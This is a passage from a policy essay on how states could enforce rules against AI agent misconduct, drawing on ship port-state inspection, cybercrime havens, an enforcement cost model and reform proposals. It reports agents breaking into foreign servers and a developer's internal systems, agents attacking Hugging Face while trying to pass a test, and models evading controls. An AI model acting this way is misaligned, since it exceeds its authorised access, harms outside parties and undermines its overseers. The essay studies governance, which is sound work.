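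A shipowner can change flags without moving the ship, office or staff, which makes the threat to leave an extreme version of the one governments hear from AI companies. A registry that becomes stricter may lose fees to a competitor, while the benefit goes mainly to foreign coasts and crews. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil.

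France could not make Liberia supervise its ships better, but France and its neighbours controlled the ports that ships needed to enter. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement to coordinate inspections of foreign ships. Other regions later set up similar systems.

An inspector boards the ship and checks its certificates, equipment and living quarters. Clear signs of trouble justify a more detailed inspection. If the defects are dangerous, the inspector can detain the ship until the owner repairs them, without anyone having to prove that the owner meant to break a rule. Detention is expensive because an idle ship earns nothing.

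The inspectors apply the main safety treaties even to ships from countries that never joined them. Under this principle, known as "no more favourable treatment", owners gain nothing in these ports by choosing a flag outside the treaties. The Anti-Bribery Convention is less able to remove the advantage of being outside its rules, because its members have much less control over what companies from non-member countries do in other countries.

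A ship's flag also affects how often port states inspect it. In the Paris system, a flag's detention record counts towards a ship's risk rating, and the riskiest ships are due for inspection about every six months, compared with every two or three years for the safest. This gives registries a commercial reason to turn away bad ships, because extreme leniency can lose them customers. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which owners still choose partly for their low costs, have had good records in European ports in recent years.

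#### What the inspection data show

In recent years, about 3–4% of ship inspections under the Paris agreement have ended in detention. That figure alone is a poor measure of safety, because inspectors concentrate on risky ships and may become stricter over time. Using Swedish inspection records, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) found that the number of defects fell by 63% between one inspection and the next. Part of that fall may be chance, since a ship that did unusually badly at one inspection would tend to do better at the next anyway.

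The insurer Allianz counted 26 large ships lost worldwide in 2023, compared with more than 200 a year in the early 1990s. Port inspections probably contributed to the decline, but so did better navigation, stronger ship designs and more accurate weather forecasts, and the totals don't show how much each one mattered.

The system fails when a ship can avoid strict ports. The "shadow fleet" carries Russian oil despite sanctions, and many of its ageing tankers trade mainly with countries that welcome the cargo. Some of the tankers have claimed the flags of states that never registered them.

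AI agents lack the two features that make port inspection practical. A large merchant ship keeps the same identification number when its name, owner or flag changes, while many agents do not identify themselves. A ship must also come into port, where inspectors can detain the whole vessel, but an agent can enter a foreign server without passing a checkpoint, and the victim's government may stop one copy while hundreds of others continue.

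Agents that need foreign customers are easier to control because their makers depend on access to foreign markets, much as shipowners depend on access to ports. Inspectors would still need agreed standards. Shipping had detailed safety treaties before the Paris agreement began, but the EU is still waiting for most of the technical standards for its AI Act.

### Cybercrime havens

International law has long barred states from knowingly letting others use their territory to harm another state. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn approaching ships.

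This duty, called due diligence, requires a state to take reasonable steps against serious harm that begins on its territory once it knows about the harm. It does not make the state liable for every crime that begins there. In principle, the duty could cover harm by a private company's AI agents as well as by criminals, even without proof that the government directed them.

Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them online. France, the Netherlands and Japan accept that it does. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations written by international lawyers, takes the same position. The United States, Britain and Israel have questioned whether enough states treat it as law. In 2015 a United Nations expert group included a similar standard in a list of voluntary norms, which both sides can cite. Doubters also have practical reasons, since a strict duty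 might require poor countries to police networks they barely understand, or encourage governments to monitor private traffic.

Legal agreement would not be enough, because nobody can inspect or detain a state that fails its duty. Ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment, have operated from Russia for years. Many avoid Russian victims and so do almost no harm within Russia. Some of their programs shut down on computers with a Russian keyboard setting. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and American officials have accused the leader of one such group, Evil Corp, of also working for Russian intelligence.

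Foreign pressure has occasionally had an effect. In May 2021 a ransomware group's attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the eastern United States, and President Biden pressed Vladimir Putin to act against such groups. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of another group, REvil, and said it had done so at America's request. Cooperation collapsed a month later when Russia invaded Ukraine.

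Russia's tolerance has little to do with building a competitive industry. A state may shelter people who attack foreigners because it does not care about the victims, dislikes their government or finds the attackers useful. Such leniency is therefore weak evidence of a competitive motive unless officials also have an industry to protect.

Leading AI developers are much easier to police than ransomware groups, because they have offices, known managers and investors who want to avoid legal trouble. Their home states would also struggle to claim they didn't know about misconduct. Once OpenAI's intrusions into Australian government websites became public, the American government knew about them, so under the stricter view of due diligence it would have to take reasonable steps to prevent more. Anonymous people who run downloadable models are more like ransomware groups, because a government may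 not know who they are or which country they are in.

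## What would make states enforce against more capable agents

A government that can easily find its leading AI developers still needs a reason to act against them. More capable agents might give it one, because they can do more damage when they break rules, but they also make the industry more valuable to the country that hosts it.

### How rising capability changes the calculation

In the earlier two-state example (p = 0.5, d = 0.2), a state did better by tolerating misconduct because enforcement prevented only 10 in harm at home and caused a competitive loss, L, of 30. Suppose better agents raise the total harm, H, from 100 to 400 and nothing else changes. Enforcement now prevents 0.5 × 0.2 × 400 = 40 in harm at home. That exceeds the loss of 30, so the state gains by enforcing its rules even if its rival does not.

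But better agents also bring in more money, so a state may lose more by holding its developers back. If L rises to 60 as well, tolerating misconduct is again the better choice for the state, by the same margin of 20 as in the original example.

| Change to the original example | Harm prevented at home | Competitive loss | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 | Tolerance |
| Harm rises to 400 | 40 | 30 | Enforcement |
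| Harm rises to 400 and the loss to 60 | 40 | 60 | Tolerance |
| 70% of the harm falls at home | 35 | 30 | Enforcement |
| Other states impose a cost of 25 on a state that tolerates misconduct | 10, plus the 25 avoided | 30 | Enforcement |

At the original values, the state enforces only if the domestic share exceeds 60% or the penalty imposed from outside exceeds 20. If neither happens, its choice depends on the ratio of the competitive loss (L) to the total harm (H). The state gains from enforcing when L / H is less than p × d, which is 0.1 here, so the competitive loss must be less than a tenth of the total harm.

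Capability could also reduce p, because better agents may be harder to catch. With harm of 400 and a loss of 30, enforcement is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 37.5% of the harm. Greater capability could therefore make states either stricter or more lenient.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats harm as a steady yearly amount, but the worst harm from capable agents may be rare and permanent. A 1% yearly chance of a disaster causing 30,000 in harm would add 300 to the expected yearly harm, raising it from 100 to 400. Officials who have never seen such a disaster may leave it out. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) argues that capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to control them, and that later failures will have much greater consequences. Just Security describes the 2026 incidents as warning shots that people could recover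 and learn from with little harm.

Waiting for better evidence is more dangerous when a harm is irreversible, because tightening a rule later won't undo the damage. This is a reason to enforce even when the formula narrowly favours tolerance. But officials who fear that a rival will gain a permanent lead can use the same reasoning to justify leniency, and uncertainty makes both fears hard to dismiss. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments may therefore also disagree about when the danger has become serious.

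Agents can also harm their own developers, as OpenAI's did when they gained administrator access to its internal systems. This raises the domestic share of the harm, but it may not lead to much more enforcement, because a developer already has good reason to protect itself. Damage to the government would probably lead to more. Just Security warns that the stakes could be much higher if a government lost control of agents it was using for its own cyber operations.

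Enforcement that makes agents more trustworthy may also help the industry grow, much as Ferguson said cases against deceptive AI companies do. CNAS (2026) predicts that without mature security frameworks, businesses will either hesitate to adopt agents or adopt them freely until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank that promotes agents for military and other uses, reports that security concerns are already delaying adoption by companies and government agencies. This argument works best for security flaws that hurt the buyer, because a company choosing an agent may care much less whether the developer's experiments harm strangers.

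### What each reform would change

| Proposal | What it changes | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability and private suits | Makes developers pay for harm even if officials are worried about L | Legislatures that override claims or grant immunity |
| Registration and identification | Raises p | Legislatures, under pressure from developers |
| Mandatory incident reports | Raises p and improves estimates of H | Congress, which could also override state reporting laws |
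| Market access conditions | Add a cost to tolerance | The developer's home state, through trade threats |
| Mutual commitments to investigate | Reward a state for protecting foreigners | Any leading AI power that stays out |
| Coordinated slowdown | Lowers L | Antitrust enforcers, courts and developers that refuse to join |

#### Liability and private suits

A victim can sue without a regulator's permission. If courts in the developer's country accept claims from foreign victims, lawsuits can make the developer pay for harm that its government would ignore.

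American victims may still lose their lawsuits, as Haykel (2025) explains in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. They must show that the defendant caused their injury and often that it was foreseeable, which is hard when several companies helped build and run an agent. Courts also lack settled standards for what a careful developer does. In four states and the District of Columbia, a victim who was even 1% at fault recovers nothing, and 33 other states bar a claim once the victim's share of the fault reaches about half. A company that ignored a known security flaw might therefore struggle to recover damages from a developer whose agents exploited it.

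Haykel suggests shifting part of the burden of proof to developers. If a victim showed that an agent had caused an injury by departing from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the court would presume the developer liable. The developer could rebut this by proving it had met the relevant standards or, if there were none, had maintained reasonable safeguards. The economic case for this rule is that developers control an agent's design and training, so they can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else.

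Legislatures could instead reduce developers' liability. A California bill, SB 813, would give developers certified by private bodies a defence against some injury claims. Haykel warns that these bodies would depend on developers for income and might compete for their business by applying lax standards.

Wider liability would make some useful agents more expensive, and developers might withdraw those that handle money or sensitive data. A more serious weakness is that lawsuits come after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster. Reed and colleagues similarly argue that when agents choose their own methods, regulators can no longer manage risk well by reviewing conduct afterwards. Supporters of liability can reply that companies take more care if they expect to pay, and that most known agent misconduct has caused harm small enough to compensate. Liability therefore works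 well for unauthorised purchases and ordinary break-ins, but it can't adequately replace safety rules where the harm could be irreversible.

#### Registration and identification

A lawsuit needs a defendant, and a victim may have little more than a record of traffic from an unfamiliar address. Arbel and colleagues want the law to connect every action by an AI to a human, much as banks must identify their customers. They also want the law to distinguish between individual agents, so that penalties can influence the agents directly.

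Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which identifiable people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. To act for it, an agent would have to present a digital certificate, and the managing AI could give other agents limited permissions. Damages would use up money and computing power that the managing AI needed for its goals. They therefore expect A-corps to obey the law and to give control only to agents with compatible goals, because A-corps that chose badly would eventually run out of resources.

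The first half of this plan, tying agents to owners, is useful even if the second half fails. It is much less certain that agents would respond to financial penalties as companies do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test and had no assets to lose.

Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough developers to adopt A-corps voluntarily, so their plan needs legislation. One difficulty is that an agent breaking into a server would not show its certificate, and under the proposal an action without a certificate does not legally belong to the A-corp. Still, if banks, cloud providers and large websites refused to deal with uncertified agents, those agents would find it harder to get money and computing power. This would do little about agents in a developer's own tests, because the developer supplies both.

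Identification also has a drawback for legitimate agents, because websites can more easily block agents they recognise, including their competitors' agents. Pattison and colleagues propose a right of access for identified agents, which would give developers more reason to cooperate.

No developer can build such a system alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, found that organisations lose control over risks as their agents move from internal systems to shared platforms and then to the open internet. The report lists agent identity standards among the infrastructure still missing.

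#### Mandatory incident reports

Even a perfect identification system would not help if nobody told the authorities about an incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the government that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took almost two months to disclose its model's break-ins, and did so only after a newspaper asked about them. No US federal law clearly requires such reports.

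US state laws set short deadlines for reporting AI incidents but define those incidents narrowly. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three states define these incidents identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Reports are supposed to make investigation possible, but a developer may not know whether an incident meets that test until somebody has investigated it.

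Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures, even if nobody was hurt. This would include events involving models that companies use only internally. Developers could send a brief notice at first and a full account once they had dealt with the problem, and authorities would have the power to investigate.

Mehta (2026) blames the Hugging Face attack on weak security at the leading developers and on flaws in regulation, in a commentary published in August by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The commentary, *Out of Bounds*, recommends enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of breaches during testing, and stronger evaluation requirements, according to a summary of the same title by Observatorio Global UDLAP. The containment standards would do the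 most to prevent harm. They would also help enforcers afterwards, because a regulator could punish a developer for an insecure test without proving that anyone intended a break-in.

A bill already in Congress could put some of these ideas into law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, would require audits and incident reports from the developers of the most advanced models, with heavier duties for larger companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor promising both protection from catastrophe and continued American leadership in AI. According to Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent verification. Defense One (2026) reported that Hugging Face also wants a standard way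 to report incidents. Even so, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had passed committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act's uniform national standards proved lax, they could also pre-empt stricter U.S. state laws.

A duty to report incidents barely reduces an agent's usefulness, since it doesn't restrict what the agent does. But it could penalize honest developers, because those that test thoroughly will find more incidents than those that hardly look. Arnold and Llerena therefore propose setting minimum standards for testing and letting companies submit some information in anonymous or combined form. These measures protect careful developers, but extending anonymity to serious break-ins would be unwise because the victims need to know whom to sue.

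Developers also cannot report what they have not noticed. The think tank IFP recommends legal protection for whistleblowers alongside incident reports. This protection would help when employees know of a problem that managers have missed or hidden. Victims should be able to report too, since Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did.

#### Market access and checks by platforms

Foreign governments can make tolerance less attractive by denying access to agents whose developers do not report incidents or cooperate with investigations. In the original example, the victim state would gain 60 if the other state enforced its rules, so it has good reason to threaten this even if carrying out the threat would hurt it.

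A ban would deprive people of agents they find useful, and the developer's home state could call it protectionism and retaliate with tariffs. A state can best answer that accusation by imposing the same conditions on domestic developers, just as European ports apply the same safety treaties to every ship. This would make American trade threats harder to justify, though it would not prevent them. A large market like the EU can also withstand retaliation better than a small country.

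Platforms could act without waiting for a government by admitting only identified agents, limiting how fast they work, or requiring confirmation before a payment. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter version, in which agents would work in a controlled market, obtain outside information through vetted gateways, and need human approval before their code, payments or messages affected the real world. That would prevent many accidents, but constant approval would remove much of the benefit of using an agent, so the approach makes more sense for risky tests than for booking a hotel.

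*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the most detailed assessment of whether such controls are practical, rates 20 tools for monitoring, verifying and restricting AI systems while they run. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. But the tools work reliably only if the company running the AI cooperates and its users have low or medium technical ability. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the AI itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

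This suggests that a lack of political will limits domestic enforcement more than technology does, at least for large companies that use known cloud providers. Governments can require those providers to identify customers and keep records, although monitoring individual requests would intrude on users' privacy. Ansari also finds that people who modify a model can remove its internal safeguards, while controls on outside platforms can remain in place. Checks by the receiving website are therefore especially useful against downloadable models, because their developers have little control over how people run them.

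#### Mutual commitments to investigate

States could try to stop tolerating misconduct together by promising to investigate whenever another government provides evidence that their domestic agents have harmed people in its country. The investigating state would preserve the developer's records, apply its ordinary penalties and explain in writing any decision to drop the case. The other states in the agreement would review its performance, as parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention do for each other.

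The written explanation would make cheating easier to notice. The bribery convention's experience suggests that any exception for national security should be narrow. Governments might still refuse to show a rival the records of their most advanced AI systems. They might be less reluctant if reviewers examined what an agent did to the victim's computers instead of the model itself, but this could still expose some technical secrets.

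Close allies could start with a more limited arrangement. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with countries that sign suitable agreements, and Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision. Ansari adds that cooperating countries could create shared certification bodies. The duty to investigate would barely hinder useful agents, because it begins only after an incident.

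Such an agreement would protect its members from one another's agents even without China. Including China would make verification much harder, and Ansari's findings suggest that no current tool could reliably check agents run by a powerful state itself. The commitment should therefore begin with companies.

#### Coordinated slowing of development

Developers could also reduce the competitive loss by slowing down together. A company that pauses may lose customers to its rivals, but it loses much less if they pause too. A joint pause would give developers time to improve containment and make strict enforcement less of a competitive disadvantage, though it would not punish misconduct.

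Antitrust law is an obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter even beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. An agreement to share warnings about a security flaw is fairly easy to defend, but an agreement to delay better products looks more like a cartel, because customers have to wait for products that competition would have given them sooner.

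In 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt by established companies to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought safety rules and antitrust protection at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow development (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

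Critics of the exemption can still support cooperation on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but propose another way to structure safety talks. The lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more joint work than the debate suggests. Most expert contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, had asked in May for clear legal protection for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity.

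Guidance of this kind would probably be enough for sharing test results and warnings, but it would not be enough for an agreement to stop releasing better models. Congress could set those limits itself, so that companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement. The public could then hold legislators responsible for the consequences, including delays to agents that might help with medicine or cyber defence.

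### Would strict rules help less careful developers?

An American slowdown would give Chinese developers time to catch up, and a milder form of this worry applies to most of the other proposals. If customers leave careful domestic developers for careless foreign ones, strict rules may increase the harm they were meant to prevent. In the original two-state example, the rival's agents inflict harm of 80 on the state. If the business that moved abroad increased this by an eighth, the extra harm of 10 would cancel the entire reduction that enforcement had achieved at home. Ansari cites a similar argument that restricting access to downloadable models without controlling hardware merely moves the risk elsewhere.

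A government can limit the loss of customers to foreign suppliers by applying its rules to every agent sold in its market, since domestic customers would then gain nothing by switching. It cannot do the same for customers in other countries. The loss also depends on the rule. Few customers would switch because a developer had to report break-ins, but a long ban on new models could drive many away.

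The argument also assumes that foreign developers are less careful, which is hard to establish. The known break-ins of 2026 involved American companies' models, but Chinese developers may have had similar incidents that nobody disclosed. If a government cites careless foreign rivals as a reason not to require incident reports at home, it also loses one of the few ways to find out how careful its own developers are.
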